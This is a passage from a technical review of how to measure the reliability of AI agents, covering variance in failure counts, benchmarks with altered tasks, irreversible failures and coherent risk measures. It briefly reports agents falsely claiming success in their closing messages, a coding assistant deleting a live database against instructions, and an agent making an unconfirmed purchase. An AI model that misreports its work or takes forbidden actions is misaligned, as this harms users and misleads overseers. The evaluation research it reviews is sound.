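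Three smaller models were first run with their randomness removed, using zero temperature and a method of calculation that doesn't depend on what else the server is processing. The share of tasks solved in all three runs, pass^3, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. If the whole process had been deterministic, each task would have succeeded in every run or failed in every run, and pass^3 would have equalled the average success rate. It remained well below that for all three models (16.6% against 29.3% for Qwen), so something outside the model's sampling still varied. Giving the agent one fixed plan for all runs didn't consistently help.

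Ambiguous instructions may also make results inconsistent, because they allow several reasonable readings and the grader may accept only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grading script required. In a separate test, they kept the original instructions but allowed up to five retries. After each failure, a simulated user either told the agent only that it had failed or explained what was wrong. Finally, they gave the agent the clarified instructions and a plan drawn from its own earlier runs. The table gives pass^3 in each case.

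| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

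Clear instructions helped every model, but some of the gain was in accuracy rather than consistency. Consistency can be measured separately by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate, which gives the chance that two more runs succeed when one has. Clarification raised that chance from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. For Kimi it fell slightly, from 70% to 69%, so Kimi became more accurate but not more consistent by this measure.

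Plans from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but hurt Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude's plans were incomplete because it often made changes through code, which their system for summarising the runs couldn't detect. The clarifications and explanations drew on the grader's criteria, and the plans used the true result of each run, so an ordinary user would probably gain less. The experiments still suggest that much of an agent's apparently erratic behaviour comes from unclear requests, which a user can fix more easily than a model's arithmetic.

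### Run noise, task difficulty and training

The split between run noise and task difficulty also determines how precisely a benchmark measures an agent. If an evaluator runs each of M randomly drawn tasks N times, Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the overall success rate is

τ²/M + (within-task variance)/(MN).

More runs per task reduce only the second term. That term is zero for the all-or-nothing agent, so repeat runs don't make the estimate more precise. For the hit-or-miss agent, a repeat run improves precision as much as a new task does. In a simulation with 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, an underestimate that would make chance differences between agents look real.

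Milletarì and Kundu then used several of these measures to compare Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on Thinkingbox, a benchmark with about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. The average success rate rose in all five, from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support and from 64.0% to 67.9% in retail. In banking support, the observed rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28. The difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 were higher after training.

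Training had mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A business that runs these tasks unattended would value that improvement, but the finite-variance criterion would probably not reflect it. Pass@20 had hardly changed, so the chance of 20 or more failures before the first success had hardly changed either, and the criterion depends on even longer runs of failures.

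## Do test results carry over to novel tasks and to failures that cannot be retried?

Zhan and colleagues take a finite mean and variance of failure counts as a sign that a system can consistently solve new challenges. A new challenge may be another draw from the task population the evaluator sampled, such as tomorrow's bug report on the same program. It may also come from a different population, such as a bug report on a program in a language nobody tested. The earlier results about batches, queues and confidence intervals apply to the first kind of challenge, but they apply to the untested language only if its bugs resemble the tested ones.

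The mean and variance of the failure count, X, depend on the system, how attempts are allocated and the task population. Meir and colleagues proved that changing the allocation alone can make an infinite mean cost per solved task finite. Changing the tasks can have just as large an effect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of conventional software also depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment was.

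A long record of success in other fields is only limited evidence of success in a new one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had produced a good enough product in all n of its past uses. If the uses are independent and every success probability was equally plausible at the start, the chance that the next use also succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). By the same arithmetic, an agent that has met its requirements in ten fields out of ten has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting them in the next one, assuming that field is no more unusual than the first ten.

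### A few very hard tasks

Suppose a system has been working on the Beta(2.5, 2.5) population, where its failure count has a mean of 1.67 and a variance of 22.2. It then moves to a setting where 0.1% of tasks have a success probability, p, of 0.00001 and the rest are as before. Each of these hard tasks takes 99,999 failures on average, so they add about 100 to the mean. The earlier formula gives the mean of X² for a task with mean m as m(1+2m), which is about 20 billion for a hard task, so the hard tasks add about 20 million to the mean of X². The new mean is about 102 and the new variance about 20 million.

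A sample of n tasks from the new setting includes at least one hard task with probability 1 − 0.999^n, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 tasks. A sample from the old setting never includes one. Finding a single hard task still gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. If exactly one of 3,000 sampled tasks is hard, the 95% confidence interval for the share of hard tasks runs from 0.0008% to 0.19%, so their contribution to the mean could be anywhere from 0.8 to 186.

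The table varies the share of hard tasks and their success probability.

| Share of hard tasks | Success probability | Added to the mean of X | Added to the mean of X² | Tasks for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 100 | 20 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 200,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 30 million |

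In the bottom row the mean rises from 1.67 to 1.68, too small a change to notice, while the variance rises from 22 to about 2,000. This sensitivity is probably the best reason to look at the variance as well as the mean, but it also makes the variance harder to carry over to a new setting. Between the top two rows, a tenfold change in p changes the contribution to the mean tenfold and the contribution to the mean of X² a hundredfold. An evaluator would also need about 30 million tasks to see what raised the variance in the bottom row.

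Every task still has p above zero, so the system meets the finite-variance criterion in every row, even though the mean failure count rises 60-fold.

The chance of using up a fixed budget of attempts is much steadier. Replacing a share ε of the tasks changes that chance by at most ε, however hard the new tasks are. With a budget of 100 attempts, the 0.1% of hard tasks raise the share of unsolved tasks from 0.02% to 0.12%.

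### How agents perform under altered conditions

Several 2026 studies altered benchmark tasks to find out how much a change of setting matters in practice. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, changed names and data formats in the tools, and reworded each instruction in five ways. Most of their 15 models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording hurt some models much more, especially on GAIA's open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few possible actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas an agent on the open web may run an entirely different search. They also warn that their changes were a small part of what happens in real use, and didn't include new versions of a tool or reorganised databases.

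*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made more disruptive changes. It took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves long tasks across several software applications. It altered each task's user request, written procedures, earlier context or tool descriptions by removing something the agent needed, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error. This produced 12 versions of each task. In every version, the original goal could still be reached by a valid route, though the agent sometimes had to ask for missing information. Here are the scores for six of the ten models.

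| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

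The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. The model with the best original score on APEX-Agents lost almost half of it, and the ten models' losses on one benchmark were a poor guide to their losses on the other. With 25 tasks, one model's original score could easily be nine points off, so comparisons between models are rough, but all ten models scored lower on both benchmarks.

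Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, also found that agents trained to use tools, whether by imitation or by reinforcement learning, performed worse to varying degrees when the requests, tools, responses or subject area differed from those in training.

These studies measured success rates, which don't determine the failure count. If the chance of success fell from 70.3% to 55% on every task, the mean failure count would rise from 0.42 to 0.82. If 21.8% of tasks became impossible and the rest didn't change, the average success rate would fall by the same amount, but the mean failure count would be infinite.

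One result from Xu and colleagues does concern the tail. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs on altered tasks used 73% more tokens on average, while the median hardly changed. A few runs with very high token use caused the increase. An evaluator who looked at typical runs would have missed them, and the variance would have been more informative than the median.

### The driving example

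Even if the test matches real use perfectly, the failure count has another problem, because it treats every failure as a step toward success. That makes sense if someone notices the failure, can undo it and can try again, and if each failure does about as much harm as any other.

Zhan and colleagues assume that the system can retry, since their definition requires it to continue until it succeeds. Yet they suggest that the Survival Game is a good guide to whether an AI model can be trusted with error-sensitive work such as autonomous driving. They reason that the failure count leaves out cases the system gets right immediately and mainly reflects the difficult ones. But a passenger killed by a driving error gets no retry, just as an individual in the game dies from a wrong answer even if the species survives.

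Suppose one driving system makes a fatal mistake in one situation in 10 million, and would always choose correctly at a second attempt. Another makes a fatal mistake in one situation in a billion, but would then repeat it 10,000 times before choosing correctly. The first system has a lower mean failure count (0.0000001 compared with 0.00001) and a lower variance, so The Survival Game ranks it as more intelligent on both measures, although it makes fatal mistakes in 100 times as many situations.

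Zhan and colleagues have a partial defence, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the mean failure count. Every task with a failure adds at least 1 to the total, so a mean of one in a billion guarantees that at most one task in a billion includes a failure. But this guarantee depends on the mean being small, which the finite-variance criterion doesn't require.

The count is also reasonable where failures are harmless. A car can crash thousands of times in a simulator, where the count measures how many crashes it took to learn. Its planning software can also generate and discard manoeuvres before the car moves. On the road, the relevant measure is whether X is zero.

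### Failures that nobody notices

Someone has to know that an attempt failed before it can be retried, and an agent's own report is unreliable. Sediqin and colleagues compared agents' closing messages with the outcomes on the 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that they could grade again. They confirmed 17 false claims of success for Claude Opus 5 and 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three other models in between. In 29 of Sonnet's 55 false claims, they found only an overstatement and no concrete defect. They stress that a false report doesn't show that the agent knew it was false.

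Misleading inputs can also hide failures. Xu and colleagues found that a wrong description of a tool lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran and returned no error, so the agent had no sign that it had misunderstood what the tool did.

A separate checker helps, but each wrong answer it accepts ends the search early and lowers the failure count, as with the imperfect verifier earlier. If the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, each attempt ends the search with probability p + (1−p)f instead of p. The next table applies this formula to the 0.1% of tasks with a success probability of 0.00001.

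| Wrong answers accepted | Added to the recorded mean | Added to the recorded mean of X² | Hard tasks that end in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 million | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 99.99% |

A checker that rejects 99% of wrong answers reduces the hard tasks' contribution to the mean of X² by a factor of a million, but it does so by accepting a wrong answer on nearly every one of those tasks. Retries make this worse, because each retry on a hard task is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer.

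Meir and colleagues' result for imperfect checkers similarly leaves out the wrong answers that the checker accepts. When a system moves on after every failure, the number of right answers accepted per attempt depends only on the average success probability and on how often the checker rejects right answers. If half of attempts succeed and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the system produces as many accepted right answers as it would with a perfect checker, but one accepted answer in 11 is wrong.

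Benchmark graders make such mistakes too. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders on the saved work, between 2 and 9 recorded passes per model became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes. They also checked whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's report was honest and whether the result was stable over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench met all four checks. A correct answer can still fail these checks, and on Terminal-Bench the most common reason for failing was instability. The results suggest that stopping the count at "the first recorded success" is often unreliable.

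### Failures that can't be undone

Some failures cannot be fixed by retrying. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Irreversible failures fit badly into the count. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, and 1% of its failures destroy something the task needs. It eventually completes a share

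p / (p + (1−p) · 0.01)

of its tasks, or 99.89%. About one task in 900 never succeeds, so the mean failure count is infinite. The criterion rejects this agent, but it would equally reject one that caused such damage once in a billion tasks. If the evaluator instead restores the original state after every failure, as many test set-ups do, the damage disappears from the count altogether and both agents pass. Neither way of counting distinguishes them.

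The count also gives every failure the same weight. An agent that makes five formatting errors per task has a far higher count than one that wrongly refunds a million dollars once in a thousand tasks, though most businesses would prefer the formatting errors. If C is the cost of one failure, and costs are independent of each other and of the count, the variance of the total cost of a task is

E[X] · Var(C) + Var(X) · (E[C])².

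Even if the failure count X has finite variance, the total harm has infinite variance when the harm from a single failure has a heavy enough tail.

### The chance of any failure

Where one failure is unacceptable, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one failure over the whole period of use. If each use fails independently with probability q, the chance of any failure in n uses is

1 − (1−q)^n.

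A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million uses without a failure, it must fail less than about once in 100 million uses.

As with the chance of exhausting a budget, n failure-free tests give a 95% upper limit on q of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this means a system with q above 3/n would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all n tests. It doesn't mean that q is below 3/n with 95% probability.

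To show that it has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. One fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

A system that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, which it must do to pass. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the required limit.

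### One failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are far stricter. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They asked what a period of perfect operation says about the future. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ, every rate is equally plausible beforehand, and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The updated density of λ is t₀·e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving a further time t is the average of e^(−λt):

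∫ t₀ · e^(−λt₀) · e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance of another 1,000. To give a system even odds of running a billion hours without a failure, someone would first have to watch it run that long without one, unless they had other grounds for confidence.

The predicted time to failure has a tail exponent of 1, so its mean is infinite however short the test was. After ten minutes without a failure, a system has an infinite expected lifetime but an even chance of failing within the next ten minutes. This infinite mean is as uninformative as the infinite means that put a system at the Limited Level, even though it sounds favorable.

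Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion from classical statistics. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

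Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't close the gap, because the faults that show up often go first and those that remain take longer and longer to appear. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time rose from 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, after 40 failures, to 70 times, after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Similarly, in a population of easy and hard tasks, a long run of failures leaves mostly hard tasks.

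Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives an input a month would need only 16 days. They thought the exception had little relevance to aircraft controls.

Testing is more relevant to AI agents because an evaluator can run many copies at once. Suppose a test takes ten minutes and a company runs 1,000 copies at a time. Supporting a limit of one failure in a million tasks requires 3 million tests without a failure, which the company could complete in about three weeks. A limit of one in a billion would take 57 years. Testing can therefore support fairly strict claims about an agent's short tasks, but not claims as strict as those made in aviation.

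### Replies and later Bayesian work

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. They said their 1993 argument had set no fixed limit, although readers often took it to rule out demonstrating a probability below about one in 10,000 or 100,000. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, they wrote, but confidence then depends more on whether the test set-up and the checker can be trusted. If the checker detects only half of all failures, n tests with no detected failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure probability, instead of 3/n. More tests will not reveal a kind of failure that the checker cannot detect.

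The other way past the limit is to bring in evidence from outside the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose starting from the probability that the software has no faults of the relevant kind at all. Let c be that probability, and let y be the chance that faulty software would have survived the r uses observed so far. After r clean uses, the chance of r more is

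(c + (1−c)y²) / (c + (1−c)y).

Nobody knows y, so a cautious assessor assumes the worst value. With c at 90%, the worst y is about 0.49, and the chance of r more clean uses is still at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for an assessor who starts with no opinion. The chance that all future uses are clean never falls below 90%, however many there are.

The 90% is hard to justify. A formal proof may justify it for a short program, but an agent that fails some of its ordinary test tasks has faults. The claim would have to be about a narrower kind of failure, such as deleting records, and the best support for it might be that the agent has no permission to delete anything.

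A more general approach, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a few beliefs from the assessor, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability of future failure-free operation under any prior that fits such beliefs. They note that the worst prior depends on the claim being assessed, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to road tests in which some failures occur, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that the method could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level if confidence is already fairly high.

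These methods usually assume that tests are independent, which may be far from true. If 1,000 tests are ten near-identical versions of each of 100 situations, they may provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and includes doubt about that assumption in the calculation.

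Bayesian methods can also estimate how much evidence from one setting should count in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an autonomous-vehicle example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace about 120 in the new one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding the old evidence raises confidence that the vehicle meets its target from 84% to 90%. The example favours reuse because adverse scenarios are rarer in the new setting (9% instead of 14%). An agent's past results would count for less if it moved to harder work.

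## Which measures of reliability would serve better?

Suppose one system fails exactly 10 times on every task, while a second fails 10 times on half of those tasks and succeeds immediately on the other half. The second system does as well as the first on half the tasks and much better on the rest, but its failure count has a variance of 25, while the first system's variance is zero. A smaller variance therefore does not guarantee a better system, although Zhan and colleagues link it to higher intelligence.

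The mean favours the uneven system (5 failures against 10), so a user has to weigh the two numbers against each other. A common way is to add them, with some weight β on the variance:

score = mean + β · variance.

A lower score is better. With β = 1, the steady system scores 10 and the uneven one scores 30. The steady system has the lower score for every β above 0.2.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example from robotics, where this score is popular. A robot can use either of two controllers, and four disturbances are equally likely. The first controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the disturbance, and the second has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. With β = 1 the scores are 3.75 and 3.4375, so the robot picks the second controller, even though its cost is higher under one disturbance and the same under the other three.

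This objection applies to ranking systems by the size of their variance, not to requiring that the variance be finite. If one system never fails more often than another, the mean of its X² can't be larger, so its variance can't be infinite while the other's is finite. Ranking systems by the mean of X² would avoid the problem, since that mean is 100 for the steady system and 50 for the uneven one.

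### When the mean and variance are enough

If a user's loss from X failures is aX + bX², the average loss is

aμ + b(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance, so the user needs nothing else. With a and b positive, the uneven system correctly comes out ahead, at 5a + 50b against 10a + 100b. The simpler score goes wrong because it leaves out μ².

Few users have a loss function of this shape. Someone who allows 50 attempts at a task may hardly care whether it fails 5 times or 15 before succeeding, but care a lot about a fiftieth failure, because the task then goes to a person.

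Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one uncertain quantity is riskier than another with the same mean. They proved that three definitions are equivalent: the riskier quantity equals the other plus noise, it has more weight in its tails, and every risk-averse person likes it less. Higher variance is necessary but not sufficient for a quantity to be riskier in this sense.

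For example, suppose System C fails 0 or 10 times with equal chance. System D fails 4 times on 10% of tasks, 5 times on 89.9% and 105 times on the remaining 0.1%. Both average 5 failures, and D has the lower variance (10.1 against 25). The user with 50 attempts would choose C, because they never run out of attempts with C but run out on one task in 1,000 with D. A user with the quadratic loss above would choose D. Both users are risk-averse, and neither choice is a mistake.

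Variance is a safe measure for any risk-averse user if the distributions differ only by a shift and a stretch, a restriction described by Rothschild and Stiglitz. Failure counts rarely meet it, because they start at zero, a large share of tasks often have no failures, and stretching one beta population's distribution can't change its tail exponent. The total for a large batch comes closer because, if the variance is finite, it roughly follows a normal curve, apart from rare overruns caused by a single task.

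The best defence of mean and variance comes from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. Markowitz (2014) writes in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* that people often mistake normal distributions and quadratic utility for necessary conditions for using mean and variance, when they are only sufficient. In practice, a careful choice based on mean and variance needs to come close to maximising expected utility for many kinds of risk-averse investor. Half a century of studies has generally supported the claim that it does, with some caveats.

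That is a fair standard, but it is hard to meet with failure counts. A smooth loss function is nearly quadratic over the range of an ordinary portfolio's returns, but a failure count can run from zero to many thousands, and a user's loss often jumps when the budget runs out.

### Exceedance probability, quantiles and expected shortfall

The exceedance probability, P(X ≥ K), is the share of tasks the system leaves unsolved after K attempts. As shown earlier, trials can give exact confidence limits on it for any distribution of failure counts.

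A quantile starts from an acceptable share of bad cases, α, and gives the matching count:

q = the smallest x for which P(X > x) ≤ α.

With α at 1%, at most one task in 100 takes more than q failures. The largest count among n random tasks falls below q with probability less than 0.99^n, which is under 5% once n reaches 299. So the largest count among 299 tasks is an upper limit for q at 95% confidence, provided the evaluator runs every task to completion. If one task hits the budget, the evaluator learns only that the limit is at least that high.

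Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean of the worst cases:

expected shortfall = q + (average of max(X − q, 0)) / α.

Expected shortfall, the mean failure count in the worst share α of cases (here 1%), is finite only if the overall mean is finite, because those cases include the whole far tail. As with the mean, trials alone can't establish an upper limit on it. Capping the count at the budget, K, solves these problems. Replacing a share ε of the tasks can then change the expected shortfall by at most Kε/α, however hard the new tasks are.

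The table applies these measures to the three symmetric beta populations and to Beta(2.5, 1500), which averages 1,000 failures per task. The last three columns use α = 1%.

| Distribution of p | Variance of X | 100 or more failures | Quantile | Expected shortfall | Expected shortfall, capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | infinite | 5.6% | 3,182 | infinite | 100 |
| Beta(1.5, 1.5) | infinite | 0.22% | 35 | 109 | 64 |
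| Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 22.2 | 0.017% | 16 | 30 | 29 |
| Beta(2.5, 1500) | 5 million | 85% | about 7,970 | about 14,300 | 100 |

The third column shows how much staffing a company would need if it had 10,000 tasks and a budget of 100 attempts per task. It should expect to hand over about 560 tasks to staff in the first population, 22 in the second, 2 in the third and 8,500 in the fourth. The first two populations are classed as "infinite" and the last two as "finite", so a company that relied on these labels would supervise the system that leaves 22 tasks unsolved and trust the one that leaves 8,500.

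The same measures also distinguish Systems A and B from earlier. System A solves 99.9% of tasks at the first attempt, but its failure count has infinite variance. System B succeeds once in a million attempts. At the 1% level, A has a quantile of 0 failures and an expected shortfall of 0.26, while B has a quantile of 4.6 million and an expected shortfall of 5.6 million.

Someone still has to use judgement to choose K or α. Zhan and colleagues removed the attempt budget from their test partly because researchers would disagree about it. But users disagree about budgets because their needs differ, and one exceedance curve over several budgets can serve all these users.

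### What a risk measure should do

Financial theorists have asked what any reasonable measure of risk must satisfy. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure "coherent" if it has all of them. In terms of failures they are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one system never fails more often than another, its risk is no higher.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding c certain failures to every task adds c to the risk.
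- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every count doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two tasks together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should meet the same standard. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. A robot that never causes higher costs than another shouldn't need a larger deposit, and a guaranteed extra cost of $100 should raise the deposit by $100.

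Two further properties bring the total to six. If two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of the separate deposits. Two robots with the same distribution of costs should also need the same deposit. Expected shortfall, the average and the worst case meet all six properties. The score that adds variance to the mean meets only two, translation invariance and the rule that equal distributions need equal deposits.

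A quantile is not subadditive, so the risk it shows for two tasks together can exceed the sum of the risks it shows for each. Suppose each of two unrelated tasks has a 0.7% chance of failing 1,000 times and otherwise never fails. The 1% quantile for each task is 0, so a manager who checked them separately would see no risk in either. But the chance that at least one of them fails 1,000 times is about 1.4%, so the quantile for the pair is 1,000. Expected shortfall is 700 for each task and about 1,005 for the pair. It correctly shows a risk in each task, and the pair's value is below the sum of 1,400 because there is some benefit from not depending on one task. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced the quantile with expected shortfall in its guidelines for market risk.

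Exceedance probability never ranks one system above another if it has at least as many failures on every task, but it ignores how far a count goes past the limit. Majumdar and Pavone consider such measures suitable for yes-or-no events, such as whether a robot hits an obstacle. Running out of attempts is such an event if the system always stops at its attempt budget. In that case, exceedance probability leaves out only information about attempts that will never be made.

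Expected shortfall is also useful when the tasks change. Every coherent measure equals the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. For expected shortfall at 1%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as before. Since the figure for Beta(2.5, 2.5) is about 30 failures, a new mix of the same tasks can't raise the average above that unless some tasks become more than 100 times as common. This limit doesn't cover kinds of task that were missing from the old mix.

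Expected shortfall can give contradictory results for systems that reassess risk as they go. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan whose expected shortfall is too high at the start but acceptable in every situation the plan could lead to one step later. Applying the measure one step at a time and compounding the results avoids the contradiction, but the final number is harder to interpret. For a single decision about whether to deploy a system, calculating expected shortfall once is enough.

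### Replacing the count with a cost

All of these measures can take a cost in place of a count. For one task, a reasonable total is

cost = attempts × price per attempt + harm done by failures + cost of handing over the task if it stays unsolved.

In the earlier comparison of formatting errors with wrong refunds, the clumsy agent makes five formatting errors on every task, and each costs $1 to fix. The careless agent wrongly refunds $1 million on one task in 1,000 and otherwise makes no mistakes.

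| Measure | Clumsy agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of failures | 5 | 0.001 |
| Mean cost | $5 | $1,000 |
| Chance of a cost above $10,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% quantile of cost | $5 | $0 |
| 1% expected shortfall of cost | $5 | $100,000 |

The careless agent scores better on the failure count. It also scores better on the quantile, because refunds are rarer than one in 100. Expressing costs in money is therefore not enough if the measure leaves out the worst cases.

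Rabanser and colleagues also include severity in their tests of agents. An AI judge labels each rule violation low, medium or high, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the worst violation sets the severity for the task. The safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation).

They leave this score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still look good. That is sensible, but the score is itself an average. An agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with low-severity violations on 4%. The severity scale also stops at 1, so it can't distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Separately reporting the share of tasks with a high-severity violation would solve the first problem.

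The average cost is enough when failures are small, numerous, independent and recoverable. Suppose each failure costs $2 to fix and the counts follow Beta(2.5, 2.5). Over 10,000 tasks, the expected cost is about $33,300, with a standard deviation of about $940, so a company can budget for the average and ignore the rest of the distribution. Majumdar and Pavone also accept expected cost when the distribution is known not to have a long tail.

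Each condition matters. The careless agent's failures are not small, so the roughly 10 wrong refunds it makes in 10,000 tasks cost $10 million, give or take $3 million. If a faulty software update makes every copy of an agent fail on the same morning, the failures are not independent, and the losses add up instead of averaging out. If a failure destroys records that nobody can restore, there may be no sensible price to put in the formula.

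### The case for keeping the variance

Engineers and managers already know what variance is, and standard capacity-planning methods use it. The mean wait in the queueing formula depends on the second moment of the number of attempts, which cannot be calculated from an exceedance probability or a quantile.

Variance is also sensitive to rare hard tasks that the other measures miss. In the earlier example, one very hard task in 10 million raised the variance from 22 to about 2,000, but it would hardly affect the chance of exhausting 100 attempts and wouldn't move the 1% quantile. If the sample contains such a task, the jump in variance gives an engineer a reason to look for it.

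The variance at a stated budget is the useful figure for both purposes, because a planner can't calculate anything from an infinite uncapped variance.

The between-task variance is also worth keeping, because it separates agents that fail on particular tasks from agents that fail unpredictably on all of them. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical models estimated the difficulty of each question and the split between these two kinds of failure.

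### What evaluators now recommend

Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the average success rate, pass@k and pass^k together, each with a standard error. They also suggest reporting the number of retries, tool calls and tokens, because an agent that eventually succeeds may still use too much time and money on long tasks.

Singh and Singh propose that a report give a direct estimate for k attempts only if the evaluator ran every task at least k times. Otherwise, it should give the range of values consistent with the data. Any forecast from a fitted curve should be labeled as model-dependent and accompanied by the model's accuracy on held-out data. They ask for the same separation between estimates and forecasts for tail exponents, so a claim that a system's variance is finite would be reported as a model's forecast rather than a measurement.

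Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to repeat each task, vary the wording and the tools, and test again as the world changes. They also score how much an agent's cost, time and number of calls vary when it repeats a task, using

exp(−standard deviation / mean),

averaged over the kinds of resource. This score has the same weakness as the variance. An agent that always costs $10 gets a perfect 1, while one that costs $1 or $10 with equal chance gets about 0.44, although it never costs more. The score is useful for judging how predictable a bill is, but a buyer should read it next to the bill itself.

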